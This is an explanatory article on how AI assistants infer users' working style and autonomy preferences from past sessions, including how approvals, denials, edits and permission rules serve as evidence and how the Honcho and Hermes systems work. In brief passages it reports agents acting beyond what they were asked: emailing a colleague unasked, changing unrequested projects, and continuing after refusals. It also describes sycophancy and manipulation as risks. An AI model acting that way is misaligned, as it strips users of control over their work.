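# Dialectic user modelling in AI assistants: inferring a user's working style and autonomy preferences from past sessions

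## What dialectic user modelling is and what it tries to infer

Dialectic user modelling is a way for an AI assistant to learn how a particular person likes to work. A language model reasons over past sessions with that person and stores what it infers. This stored description, called the user model, can also include things the person stated directly. Later, when the assistant has to decide how long a reply should be, or whether to send a message without checking first, it asks the language model about the person and gets an answer in ordinary language.

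A hypothetical software developer works with an assistant over three sessions. In the first, the assistant proposes edits to her test files and waits for approval, which she gives at once. In the second, it explains a failed build in six paragraphs, and she rewrites the explanation as two sentences before passing it on. In the third, it finishes the task she set, then emails a colleague about the result without being asked, and she objects.

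A log keeps all of this word for word, including the timing of the approval. A list of facts keeps the test framework she uses and the colleague's name. Neither specifies how the assistant should act in session four. A user model is meant to do so by stating that she lets test edits through without review, wants short explanations, and wants the assistant to ask before it writes to other people. She never said any of this. The system inferred it, and any of it could be wrong. For example, she may have approved quickly because she was late for a meeting.

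The stop for approval in the first session is a check-in, a point where the agent (an assistant that uses software tools as well as replying) pauses to ask for approval, a choice or information. Her working style is her recurring pattern of delegating, reviewing, correcting and communicating. Assistants commonly store what they know about it in one of two ways. File memory is a text file of notes that the language model reads in full. Retrieval-based memory stores messages or extracted facts, and the model receives only the items most similar to the current request.

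A user model is legible to the extent that the developer can see what it contains about her, why, and what it changes. Legibility matters because an assistant can adapt to her badly and still please her. If it stops mentioning a flaw in her tests because she seems to dislike long replies, that is sycophancy, which means agreement or deference where the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance. An assistant could also exploit her impatience to get her to accept a doubtful change. This is manipulation, or influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of informing it.

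### Preferences about content and preferences about help

A content preference is about what a user likes or chooses, such as a cuisine or a programming language. An interaction preference is about how the user wants to be helped, such as how much detail, explanation, initiative and confirmation they want. For example, two assistants can book the same restaurant table, one after asking five questions and the other after asking none, and a user may be happy with only one of them. An autonomy preference is the interaction preference about what the assistant may do without asking.

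Earlier research on personalisation separated content from presentation (style and tone). *PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that this division is too narrow for agents, which also choose when to ask for confirmation, how to collect missing details and what to do after a tool fails. It sorts these choices into 14 attributes with 31 settings. Because its agents carry out single tasks, the attributes cover such things as whether the user sees the parameters of a tool call and whether the agent retries silently after an error.

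The same four researchers then rewrote the attributes for assistants that serve one person for months. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemPABench, a test environment in which agents assist simulated users at work and in their personal lives. MemPABench's 14 attributes fall into four dimensions.

| Dimension | Attribute | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Expression style | Tone and formality | casual, consultative or formal |
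| | Verbosity | terse or detailed |
| | Emotional engagement | task-focused or relationship-focused |
| | Guidance level | assumes the user knows the terms and steps, or explains them |
| Disclosure | Reasoning visibility | shows or hides the grounds for an answer |
| | Uncertainty expression | shows or hides the agent's doubts |
| | Process visibility | silent, a sentence before and after, or full narration |
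| Initiative and autonomy | Autonomy level | reactive, self-directed or autonomous |
| | Proactive outreach | stays silent or contacts the user when a relevant event occurs |
| | Task expansion | only the items the user named, or adjacent work as well |
| | Solution breadth | one recommendation, or several options with their trade-offs |
| | Capability boundary | tries a workaround when blocked, or hands the problem back |
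| Information flow | Information elicitation | fills gaps with defaults, asks everything at once, or asks one thing at a time |
| | Topic management | handles all topics in one reply, or one at a time |

Li and colleagues define every setting by what the agent visibly does. A terse reply gives the answer or next action in its first sentence, adds at most one supporting point and ends without a summary. A reactive agent reads files and records on its own but asks before each draft, record change or action that reaches other people. A self-directed agent also drafts and makes routine record changes on its own, but asks before key record changes and anything that reaches other people. An autonomous agent does all of this without asking and reports afterwards.

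This differs from PrefIx, where the confirmation attribute can be set for every action, for a batch of actions, or for none. None of these settings fits the developer, who accepted an edit but objected to an email. "Self-directed" fits both reactions because it distinguishes actions by what they affect rather than by how many there are. Her objection to the email is still ambiguous in the newer scheme. She may have minded that the agent acted without approval, which concerns autonomy level, or that it added work she had not requested, which is task expansion. The agent should check in before the next email in the first case and send none in the second.

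The research behind the 14 attributes is uneven. For verbosity, Li and colleagues cite a study of a working voice assistant, in which no reply style was best overall and personality did not predict the preferred length. For topic management, they rely on analogies from appointment-booking systems and from lessons that teachers split into segments. They present the links between personality traits and settings as their own expectations. The scheme is a workable vocabulary for what a user model might contain, but nobody has shown that people's preferences divide into these 14 attributes.

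### Where the word "dialectic" comes from

The name comes from Plastic Labs, the maker of Honcho, a platform for personalising AI applications. Honcho's Dialectic API (an API is an interface through which one program calls another) connects two language models. One runs the application and has the details of the task. The other runs inside Honcho and has access to what the system has gathered about the user. The first model can send the second a question and receive an answer, both in plain English.

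Suppose the developer's assistant has fixed a bug and has to decide how to report it. A conventional interface would let it look up a field such as "preferred reply length", but only if someone had thought to create that field. With the Dialectic API, the assistant can ask whether the developer would want to hear about the two fixes it tried and abandoned. It can also submit a draft reply for revision, ask why she is behaving as she is, or keep asking questions until it has enough context.

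Plastic Labs justifies the word "dialectic" by its classical sense, in which two parties seek the truth through reasoned dialogue. One model is expert in the service and the other in the user, and discussion is supposed to give each what it lacks. The analogy is loose because classical dialectic advances by objection, while a call to this interface can be a single question and answer in which neither model challenges the other. The user takes no part in the discussion. Plastic Labs also claims in its announcement that this approach is far richer than searching stored session logs, but it is the vendor and offers no measurements.

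Nous Research's documentation page *Honcho Memory* uses "dialectic reasoning" more loosely, for the whole process by which Honcho analyses conversations and draws conclusions about a user's preferences, habits and goals. That process can include a reconciliation pass, which checks earlier passes for contradictions and produces a synthesis. This step is optional, and the default configuration runs only one pass, though readers who associate dialectic with thesis and antithesis will probably assume that reconciliation is the point of the name. A single model can reconcile conflicting evidence about a user without any dialogue, and dialogue between two models does not ensure that they notice the conflict.

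Hermes Agent did much to spread the word "dialectic" beyond Plastic Labs' own customers. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* describes it as an autonomous coding and task agent that runs in the terminal and can be reached on more than 20 messaging platforms. Honcho support began as an opt-in part of Hermes and is now a plugin that Plastic Labs maintains, with settings that have names such as "dialecticDepth". For a user it knows nothing about, the system starts from a fixed query: "Who is this person? What are their preferences, goals, and working style?" Outside the two companies, a page of personal notes titled *Honcho* uses the full phrase "dialectic user modeling" for what Hermes gets from Honcho. That is thin evidence that the phrase is widely used, and the practice itself is easier to find.

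### User models before language models

User modelling is decades older than today's AI assistants. The *Preface* to an issue of the journal *Computational Linguistics* on user modelling traces the field to 1978, when Allen, Cohen and Perrault began publishing on the intentions behind what speakers say, and 1979, when Elaine Rich reported on Grundy, a program that recommended novels.

Rich's *User Modeling via Stereotypes* (1979) sorts user models along three dimensions: whether they describe a typical user or an individual, whether the user writes them or the system infers them from behaviour, and whether they hold short-term information, such as the current goal, or long-term characteristics. Rich chose individual, inferred, long-term models, and dialectic user models are of the same kind. Her reasons for not simply asking people still apply. A full picture would take too many questions,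 and people describe themselves unreliably; she cites psychological experiments in which subjects reported poorly on their own thinking.

Grundy used stereotypes, clusters of characteristics that tend to occur together, as a shortcut. It asked new users for a few words about themselves, and each word it recognised could trigger one or more stereotypes. Each entry in the resulting user model had an attribute, a value, a confidence rating from 0 to 1000, and the justifications for believing it. One user told Grundy that she was a feminist and an intellectual. Grundy rated her piety at −3 on a scale from −5 to +5, a weighted average of the predictions from three stereotypes. Because those predictions conflicted, the confidence rating was only 423.

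Grundy could correct its inferences because it kept the justifications for them. In Rich's sample dialogue, a man includes "jewish" among the words he uses to describe himself, and Grundy infers an interest in the relationship between man and God. He rejects the novel it picks. Grundy then asks about its reasons one at a time, starting with the least certain, until it finds the false one and changes that entry.

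Rich tested Grundy on 23 people. With the user model switched on, they called 102 suggestions good and 39 bad, a success rate of 72 per cent. With books chosen at random, they called 54 good and 60 bad, or 47 per cent. A "good" suggestion meant only that the user said he might like the book. Grundy also used the model to choose which features of each book to mention, while the random condition chose these at random too, so some of the gain may have come from better-tailored descriptions.

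Grundy modelled content preferences. Rich notes that a user model could also guide phrasing, for instance to suit a user's education, but Grundy's did not. In 1993, Microsoft Research began a project on when and how to help users. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013) describes a prototype for the Excel spreadsheet program that detected signs of trouble, such as a search through several menus, a sudden pause or an undo. A Bayesian network (a graph of variables linked by conditional probabilities) used these signs to estimate how likely the user was to have each of about 40 problems, and how likely they were to want help at that moment. When the probability that the user wanted help passed a threshold the user had set, a small window offered assistance. If the user ignored it, the window displayed an apology and closed.

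Before building the network, the team had human experts do the job. The experts watched users' screens from another room and typed advice, which the users believed came from an experimental help system. The experts could often work out what someone was trying to do, but they were typically unsure, and bad advice was harmful. Users took it seriously and began trying the features it mentioned. The experts took this as proof that they had guessed right and gave more advice based on the same wrong guess. Any system that infers preferences from reactions to its own behaviour can make the same mistake.

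The Office Assistant, which shipped with Microsoft Office in January 1997 and reached millions of people, grew out of Lumière but left out much of it. It kept no persistent profile of the user, did not reason about competence and considered only the most recent events. It also lacked the control Lumière gave users over interruptions. According to Horvitz and colleagues, it did not offer help based on inferred need, and showed results only when a user asked.

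In both systems, the designers had to define in advance everything the user model could represent, as attributes in Grundy and as 40 problems in Lumière. A language model writing free text has no such limit, and could write that the developer accepts edits to tests but not to emails. But its sentences have no confidence rating or justification unless somebody designs the system to attach one.

### Why one person needs more than one setting

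A system that models interaction preferences has to notice when they change, a problem Rich expected systems that model long-term characteristics to be able to avoid. Li and colleagues treat each preference as a state indexed by user, context (work or personal life), attribute and time. With fourteen attributes in two contexts, each user has 28 settings, any of which can change.

Context matters because the same action has different consequences in different settings. Someone may let an agent act freely on work tasks and still want to approve every message to family. In studies that Li and colleagues collect, people found phone notifications most disruptive in the middle of a task and at work. People who could set a chatbot's formality chose different levels for different applications, and their gender, age and job role did not predict the choice.

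Such findings are evidence against using stereotypes to infer this kind of preference. In a small check in MemPABench, language models given only a user's occupation, living arrangements and relationships guessed 46.4 per cent of the settings correctly, against 45.2 per cent for chance.

In MemPABench, 18 of the 56 user-attribute pairs have different settings for work and personal life. One simulated user, User C, wants terse answers at work and detailed ones elsewhere. The share is weak evidence about real people, because the researchers based their four users on characters from two television comedies, inferred most of the 112 settings from the scripts and chose the other 25 themselves. They inferred User C's preference for terse answers at work from a single scene, in which the character asks about the origins of a holiday and then cuts off the elaborate reply. The character also makes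 long speeches at work. How someone talks can differ from how they want others to talk to them, so a user model that infers a preference from the user's own prose can get it backwards.

Preferences also change after something goes wrong. A user who has let an agent send messages freely may want to approve similar messages after one goes out too early. Li and colleagues give each simulated user five such reversals over four months, each following from an action by the agent. The earlier evidence was sound when the system gathered it, and there is still more of it than of the new evidence, so a model that weighs all sessions equally will keep sending messages without approval. For the developer, storing "lets the assistant act alone" is therefore not enough. The entry has to record which actions she meant, whether the permission extends beyond work, and whether it predates the email.

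## What a user's past behaviour reveals about working style

The developer immediately approved the edits to her test files, which is fair evidence that she found them acceptable but much weaker evidence that she would have preferred the assistant not to ask. Many people approve almost every request and still want to be asked, like a manager who signs every expense claim but would object if claims stopped arriving. A system that infers autonomy preferences therefore has to assess separately whether the user accepted the action and whether she welcomed the question.

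### Approvals

Approvals are weak evidence that a user wants fewer check-ins, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a system starts with a 50 per cent probability that a user wants fewer check-ins. Users who want fewer check-ins approve 95 per cent of requests, and everyone else approves 85 per cent. Each approval multiplies the odds by 95/85, or about 1.12, so five approvals raise the probability only to about 64 per cent.

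Now suppose that, instead of approving five requests, the user says "stop asking" once, and that users who want fewer check-ins are ten times as likely as others to say this. The probability that the user wants fewer check-ins rises from 50 to about 91 per cent, about as much as 21 approvals in a row would raise it. A single denial cancels about ten approvals under the same invented rates, because users who want fewer check-ins deny 5 per cent of requests and the others deny 15 per cent.

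The calculation also overstates the evidence by treating each approval as independent. If the developer approved five requests in two minutes because she was late for a meeting, the approvals share one cause and together are only slightly stronger evidence than a single approval, which would bring the system's estimate to 53 per cent.

At real approval rates, an assistant can learn even less from each approval. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). If those users fall into two groups of equal size that receive equal numbers of prompts, the groups' approval rates can be no further apart than 100 and 94 per cent. Five approvals then raise the probability that a user belongs to the group that approves more often from 50 to at most 58 per cent.

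An approval may not show that the user accepted the action. For a coding study, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers and replace one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) blocked it. About 17 per cent blocked it when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual, and those who reached 50 prompts may have approved prompts quickly from the start. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing manual approval as the default.

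Software practitioners give similar accounts of their own behaviour. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use AI agents and then surveyed 115. One interviewee often approved requests without much thought because they were "in a rush to deliver something or to finish something". Another had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests became familiar. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 33.6 per cent said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6 per cent said they approved by default. These are volunteers describing themselves, and people probably under-report their own inattention.

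Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated clicks on "allow" should not, by themselves, count as evidence that a user wants the system to make the same decision in future. Their warning applies to any system that uses past decisions to learn when to ask for input, as Hedwig does for coding agents.

### Denials

A denial is evidence that the user objects to a particular action in a particular situation. It also shows that the check-in was useful, because it let the user stop that action. She may still resent having to catch it and wish the agent had known not to propose it.

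It is harder to infer how far a user's objection extends. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees questions every deletion request and prefers to delete the files by hand if the deletion is justified. A user model that recorded "does not want files deleted" would be wrong, because this person objects to the agent doing the deleting. In the survey, 67.3 per cent of respondents were less likely to grant a request that did not fit the task, so a user can deny a command during one task and approve it during another.

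The same interviewee refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, while debugging. Codex eventually stopped asking and continued with a different approach, and the interviewee could not tell whether that approach respected the earlier refusals. A user who denies access to a password file may be ruling out only that file or anything that needs the password, and the denial looks the same either way.

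### Interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that more experienced Claude Code users let the agent run without manual approval more often, but also interrupted it more often. In sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20 per cent of the time, compared with over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users in about 9 per cent. Frequent interruptions therefore do not necessarily mean that a user wants closer control.

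Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners approve each step and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. It also gives other possible reasons. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so part of the increase in automatic approval may come from people changing a default they never wanted. Users who disliked the agent may also have left before reaching 750 sessions. Whichever of these reasons apply, a system that treats every interruption as a request for more check-ins would be wrong about many users who have chosen to work without them.

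Claude also sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In the largest category, at 32 per cent, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17 per cent came when the agent was slow, hanging or excessive, 7 per cent when users had enough help to continue alone, 7 per cent when they wanted to take the next step themselves, and 5 per cent when they changed the requirements. Of these causes, only the wish to take the next step relates directly to autonomy. Because of privacy rules, the researchers could not check Claude's labels by hand against the underlying sessions.

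In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026), 20 people each completed 20 tasks with a browser agent, ten set by the researchers and ten they chose themselves. Participants stepped in to correct errors or free a stuck agent, to enforce preferences it had missed, and to handle things it did badly, such as captchas. The first and third reasons depend mainly on the agent's competence, so the same user would interrupt a better agent less often.

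The researchers measured how often and how late in the task each person intervened, how much they did, and whether they handed control back. They then used a clustering algorithm to sort the participants into four styles.

| Style | Interventions | Control afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | rare | the agent completes most tasks alone |
| Collaborative | selective, and earlier in the task | the user consistently hands it back |
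| Hands-on | frequent and extensive, fairly late | user and agent alternate |
| Takeover | infrequent, usually late | the user tends to keep it and finish the task |

Hands-off and Takeover users both intervene rarely, so counting interventions would group them together. But Takeover users end up doing the work themselves, which is poor evidence that they are happy to leave it to the agent. An assistant can therefore learn more from what users do after they interrupt than from the interruption itself.

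The four styles describe 20 people using one agent, an average of five per style. The algorithm returns as many groups as researchers request, so getting four groups is not evidence that there are four distinct styles. The same participants took a larger share of the actions on assigned tasks (21.6 per cent) than on tasks they chose (16.1 per cent), which suggests that behaviour depends on the task as well as the person.

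Guo and colleagues also trained models to predict, at each step, whether the user would intervene. They report that training raised the models' accuracy by 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points. Their best model was right on 85.3 per cent of steps. A rule that never predicts an intervention has the same accuracy, because users did not intervene at most steps. The F1 score combines the share of interventions a model finds with the share of its predicted interventions that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The trained model scored 0.302, compared with 0.257 for predicting an intervention at every step.

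When the team put such predictions into a working agent, 16 people rated it 36.8 per cent higher on average than participants had rated the earlier version. Only four of the 16 had used the earlier version, and all four used it before the new one. The gain is encouraging, but the comparison cannot show how much of it came from the predictions and how much from differences between the two groups of raters.

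### Edits and reverts

When a user edits an agent's output, the changes are good evidence of what the user wanted that output to be like. If a developer cuts an explanation from six paragraphs to two sentences, that suggests she prefers short explanations, though she may have shortened it for a colleague who was going to read it. Edits are weaker evidence of whether the user wants the agent to do the work or would rather do it herself.

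Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, observed professional designers sharing a canvas with an agent in Figma, a design application. In the larger of two studies, 12 designers worked over two days with CLEO, an agent that tracks a user's edits and decides whether each one should change its plan. The designers worked at the same time as the agent in 33.73 per cent of 255 turns. They sometimes edited an element to demonstrate a change the agent should apply elsewhere. At other times they completed one of its pending subtasks, or copied an unfinished output and developed it separately. In a log, all three can look like a user changing the agent's work, but only the demonstration is an instruction, and the separate copy may need no response.

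Some edits also expressed preferences that the designers had not considered until they saw the agent's partial results. A system infers too much if it assumes that the designers held such a preference from the start of the project, or that it applied to earlier work.

When a user reverts an agent's work, that is evidence that she did not want the result. The reason could be a bug, a change of mind, an experiment she always meant to throw away, or the scope of the changes. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others as well. Undoing those extra changes would be evidence about task expansion, not about the quality of the work.

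Reverts are especially useful for reassessing earlier approvals. If the developer approves an edit and undoes it an hour later, she may have approved it without reading, or the prompt may have given a poor description of the edit. But some people review edits by reverting the ones they don't want. Another interviewee relied on backups and version control to recover from an agent's mistakes. Someone who works like this may let edits through because they are easy to undo, in which case an occasional revert doesn't mean that she wants more check-ins.

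### Plan corrections

Some agents present a plan before they start. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans and 3 per cent of permission requests. This suggests that people read plans more closely, and that a correction reflects more thought than a click on "allow". But part of the gap must arise because a plan contains many steps, any of which can be wrong, while a permission request usually covers one command.

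A correction is good evidence that something in the plan did not suit the user, but often the problem was the content. Participants in Guo and colleagues' study often left out details, such as the brand of toothpaste they wanted, until they saw the agent heading for the wrong choice. Such a correction reveals a preference about content, but it does not establish that the user wants to approve every future plan. She might be happy to skip approval once the agent knows the brand.

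### Permission settings

A standing rule is better evidence than an approval because the user sets it with future actions in mind. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands (text commands to the operating system) run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

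These rules often allow more than their purpose requires. Many cover every command that runs a programming language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. A user who wrote one to stop prompts about a test script may not have decided to let the agent do everything Python can do. A user model should record each rule's purpose, if known, alongside the rule.

In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2 per cent of respondents were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. A permissive setting in such an environment is evidence of how safe the user considers it, and she may want much tighter control on her own laptop. Some interviewees also gave blanket approval but made firm exceptions for credentials or sensitive code.

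A setting that the user never changed is hardly any evidence of what they prefer. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several plans began in auto mode, in which a classifier, rather than the user, reviews actions. Someone who stays in auto mode may prefer it or may not have noticed it, and the same was true of people who kept manual approval before the change.

### Explicit complaints

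"Stop asking" is strong evidence because it is directly about whether the agent should ask. But it doesn't specify what the agent should stop asking about, or for how long. The developer might mean test edits, everything in this project, or anything until her deadline has passed. She might also object to the form of the questions, for instance because they arrive one at a time when a single list would do. In the invented example, the probability rose to 91 per cent on the assumption that people who want fewer check-ins are ten times as likely as others to make the remark. If they are only five times as likely, because others also say it when a single question annoys them, the probability rises to 83 per cent.

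Someone who complains about the effort of oversight may still want to keep control. The interviewee who preferred to delete files by hand also said that reading and deciding on each request was exhausting. This person wants oversight to take less effort, perhaps through clearer prompts or fewer trivial ones. An agent that responded by acting alone would remove the effort, but also the control they want to keep.

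Complaints that an agent acted without asking need the same care. They tend to follow a specific bad outcome, and the user may be objecting more to that outcome than to not being asked.

### Silence

The fact that a user never intervenes reveals very little by itself about how they like to work. The Hands-off participants in Guo and colleagues' study never intervened, so the researchers had to exclude them when training their models. Those participants may have been satisfied, or may not have cared enough about the tasks to check. More than half of the tasks people chose for themselves were simple requests for information, so there was often little at stake.

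Users may also leave an agent alone because they are busy with something else. In Son and colleagues' smaller study, ten designers watched an agent build web pages step by step. While it worked, some gathered reference images or prepared material for later sections, and one began researching the next section after seeing the agent's direction. The designers held back partly because of this other work and partly because the agent, unlike CLEO, could not distinguish their edits from its own and sometimes misread or reversed them. A log would show these designers as hands-off even though they wanted to take part.

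Users can review an agent's work after the session, when the agent has no record of it. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 52.3 per cent checked results once the agent had finished, and 40.2 per cent let it run with little active monitoring. One interviewee with three hours to deliver would read nothing, test the result and ship it if it worked. The agent cannot distinguish a careful reviewer's silence from that of someone under such pressure. Once it stops asking for approval, it also no longer receives the denials that could correct a mistaken inference.

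### Stated and revealed preferences

A stated preference is what people say they want, and a revealed preference is what their choices suggest they want. Complaints and deliberate settings mostly express stated preferences, while approvals and interruptions express revealed ones. The two can conflict, and it is not obvious which a user model should follow.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment with 113 people from outside the software industry. Participants first said how an assistant should handle eight example actions, two each for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They then supervised a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was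 travelling.

One group approved or denied each action. In another, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. A third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each category in advance, and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules.

The experiment found no evidence that people's own rules brought the results closer to what they had said they wanted. Agreement with their earlier answers was 3.3 percentage points lower than in the group with model review, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 10.8 points lower to 4.2 points higher, so a small benefit remains possible.

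When an "ask" rule sent one of the seven unnecessary actions back to participants, they approved it in 133 of 199 cases (66.8 per cent). A system that learned from approvals alone would have inferred that it could stop asking them, even though they had just written rules requiring it to ask. Yan cannot explain why these participants approved more often than the group that decided on every action (40.3 per cent), partly because their rules determined which prompts they saw.

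Stated preferences were also unstable. In 66 of the 140 combinations of person and category, participants gave different answers to the two examples. In another 22, they said "allow" twice or "never" twice, but only half of these became the matching rule. The categories may have been too broad. Someone can reasonably want an assistant to pay for an airport ride but not a lounge pass, and "ask" is then the only rule that fits both. The study also simulated a single day in which nobody's money or messages were at risk, so people may have approved actions they would refuse in real life.

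Rich argued for inference because people describe themselves unreliably, and these shifting answers support her. But behaviour under time pressure is no more reliable a record of what someone wants. Yan suggests combining inference with self-report by having the system look for a pattern in repeated decisions, propose a narrow rule, and let the user confirm it. The developer's assistant could ask whether edits to test files may go through without review, while emails still need her approval. Her answer would be better evidence of her preferences than a series of approvals, provided she does not click through that question too.

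## How a dialectic system turns conversations into conclusions about the user

According to Plastic Labs, when Hermes Agent uses Honcho, Honcho builds its model of the user from the user's messages. That includes a typed "yes, go ahead", but if the developer clicks a button or rewrites an explanation in another program, Honcho receives the action only if someone has written code to submit it as a message. Many of the clues that approvals, edits and reverts give about working style may therefore never reach Honcho.

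Honcho does receive her objection to the email, because she types "Check with me before you email anyone." It can then process this message in four stages, which run at different times.

| Stage | When it runs | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | immediately | the message, word for word, and a queued reasoning task |
| Deriver | soon afterwards, in the background | conclusions about what the user stated |
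| Dreamer | occasionally, while the user is inactive | patterns, corrections and a short profile |
| Dialectic agent | when an application asks a question | an answer in plain English |

### Writing conclusions

Hermes sends messages to Honcho from a background thread. Honcho stores each message and queues the reasoning task without waiting for a language model, so the user sees no delay. The next stage, which Plastic Labs calls the Deriver, works through the queue and writes two kinds of conclusion. An explicit conclusion restates what the user wrote, for example "The user told the assistant to check with her before emailing anyone." A deductive conclusion must follow with certainty from explicit ones, for example "The user does not want the assistant to email her colleagues without asking."

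Honcho attaches these conclusions to a peer, its term for any person or agent in a conversation. A peer's conclusions, session summaries and profile make up its representation. When the peer is a person, this representation is Honcho's user model. According to Plastic Labs, Honcho by default writes a short summary of a session every 20 messages and a long one every 60.

Plastic Labs gives differing accounts of when deduction happens. In its documentation, it assigns deduction to the Deriver. In its announcement of Honcho 3 on *The Honcho Blog* (2026), it describes a first stage that captures only explicit information and leaves deduction to the Dreamer. If the announcement is right, the user model contains little more than restated messages until the Dreamer runs.

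### Looking for patterns

Honcho schedules the Dreamer, which Plastic Labs describes as experimental, only once it has at least 50 new conclusions about the user and at least eight hours have passed since the last run. Honcho then waits for 60 minutes without messages, and any new message cancels the pending run. Someone who uses the assistant lightly may go a long time without a run.

During a run, two agents work in sequence. One replaces outdated facts, resolves contradictions and adds implications that the Deriver missed. The other looks for patterns, such as a tendency to reschedule meetings under stress. It needs at least two source conclusions for each pattern and assigns a confidence level based on how many observations support it.

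Both agents can update the short profile, or peer card. Plastic Labs' *Peer Card* defines it as a list of up to 40 facts that stay true across sessions and contexts, and gives "PREFERENCE: Prefers concise responses" as an example. Interaction preferences fit this format badly because they vary with context and over time. Each entry is one line of text, with no field for its date or the evidence behind it. Honcho keeps only the first 40 facts, so it discards a new preference added to the end of a full card.

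### Answering questions about the user

Honcho derives conclusions whether or not it receives a question about the user. When Hermes sends one, Honcho starts the Dialectic agent, a language model with search tools. The agent begins with the peer card and the conclusions most relevant to the question. It can then search for more conclusions, retrieve the original messages and trace a conclusion back to its premises before answering. Unlike derivation, answering happens while the application waits.

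The setting "dialecticCadence" is the minimum number of turns between questions to Honcho, according to both Nous Research's list of settings and Plastic Labs' description. A turn is a user message and the reply to it. Elsewhere, Nous Research blurs the distinction between asking Honcho questions and deriving conclusions about the user, saying that Honcho analyses the conversation and derives insights after each turn, subject to dialecticCadence. Raising the setting from two to five to save money results in fewer answers about the user, but Honcho still derives conclusions from the user's messages as before.

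A wrong conclusion usually lasts longer than a wrong answer because it stays in the representation, where it can distort every later answer. The effect of a wrong answer ends when Hermes replaces it, unless the agent has acted on it or saved it as a new conclusion.

### What Hermes adds to the prompt

Hermes adds two layers of information from Honcho to the prompt, the text that the assistant's language model receives before it replies. The base context contains the session summary, the user's representation and peer card, and similar material about the assistant. Hermes refreshes this layer every turn. The dialectic supplement contains the Dialectic agent's latest answer, which Hermes requests at most once every two turns by default and limits to 600 characters, or roughly 100 words.

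The 600-character limit applies only to the supplement. The base context has no limit by default, so the assistant may read far more about the user than the setting suggests. According to *Honcho*, the instructions that Hermes loads for its agent, if someone sets a limit, Hermes shortens the session summary first, then the representation, and preserves the peer card. The assistant would therefore lose detailed conclusions before it lost a peer card line such as "Prefers concise responses".

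Hermes also selects the question. It sends the general question about the person's preferences, goals and working style when it has no base context yet. Once it has some, it sends a question about the session so far: "what context about this user is most relevant?" Neither question concerns a particular action. While the developer is fixing a bug, a good answer might include her test framework and her preference for short explanations, but there is no obvious reason to include anything about email, which nobody has brought up yet.

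The agent can use a tool to ask Honcho a more specific question, such as whether the developer would want it to email a colleague about the fix. That would be the most useful question to ask before the third session's mistake. But under the *Honcho* instructions, the agent should use this tool sparingly, because each call costs money and the automatic questions already supply context. The agent therefore has to recognise that an email might be a problem before it can find out that she objects.

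Nous Research and Plastic Labs, which maintains the plugin, disagree about where in the prompt this material goes. Nous Research says it goes in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Plastic Labs says Hermes adds it to the user's message, so that the unchanged system prompt can stay in a cache and cost less to process. If Plastic Labs is right, the assistant has to distinguish guesses about the developer from her request in the same message.

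### Extra passes

Hermes can query Honcho in up to three passes, but by default it runs only the first. The first pass uses the general or session-specific question. The second is a self-audit that looks for gaps in the initial assessment and adds evidence from recent sessions. The third reconciles the first two.

Even with three passes enabled, Hermes skips the remaining ones if a pass returns what Nous Research calls a "strong signal", meaning long, structured output. Length and structure are poor signs of accuracy, because a language model can write a long, orderly description of a preference the user does not have. Hermes would then skip the later passes on the kind of answer that most needs an audit.

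The amount of reasoning also varies between passes. Honcho offers five levels, from minimal to max, and Hermes uses "low" as its base level. Under the automatic scheme in the *Honcho* instructions, a three-pass run uses minimal reasoning first, then the base level, then low. The instructions describe this as saving full depth for the final synthesis. If the base level were "high", however, the final reconciliation would use less reasoning than the self-audit before it. Someone who wants a careful reconciliation has to set the level of each pass by hand.

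Plastic Labs and Nous Research publish no measurements of how much the extra passes improve answers. The extra passes may well help when the first answer overlooks something in the store. Nous Research says it uses them at the start of a session because a single pass on a new user often returns little output.

### Whose messages count

Honcho can model the assistant as well as the user, and it can keep a separate record of the information each has about the other. Nous Research's *Honcho Memory Provider* (2026) explains the four switches that control this and two presets that set them together.

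| Switch | Effect when on | Directional | Unified |
|---|---|---|---|
| User observes self | Honcho models the user from her messages | on | on |
| User observes others | the user's peer observes the assistant's messages | on | off |
| Assistant observes self | Honcho models the assistant from its messages | on | off |
| Assistant observes others | the assistant's peer observes the user's messages | on | on |

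New installations have used the directional preset by default since April 2026, while older ones without an explicit choice keep the unified preset. Plastic Labs' *Directional Representations* advises that most applications do not need directional views. They are mainly useful when participants should know different things, such as in a game where characters hold private conversations.

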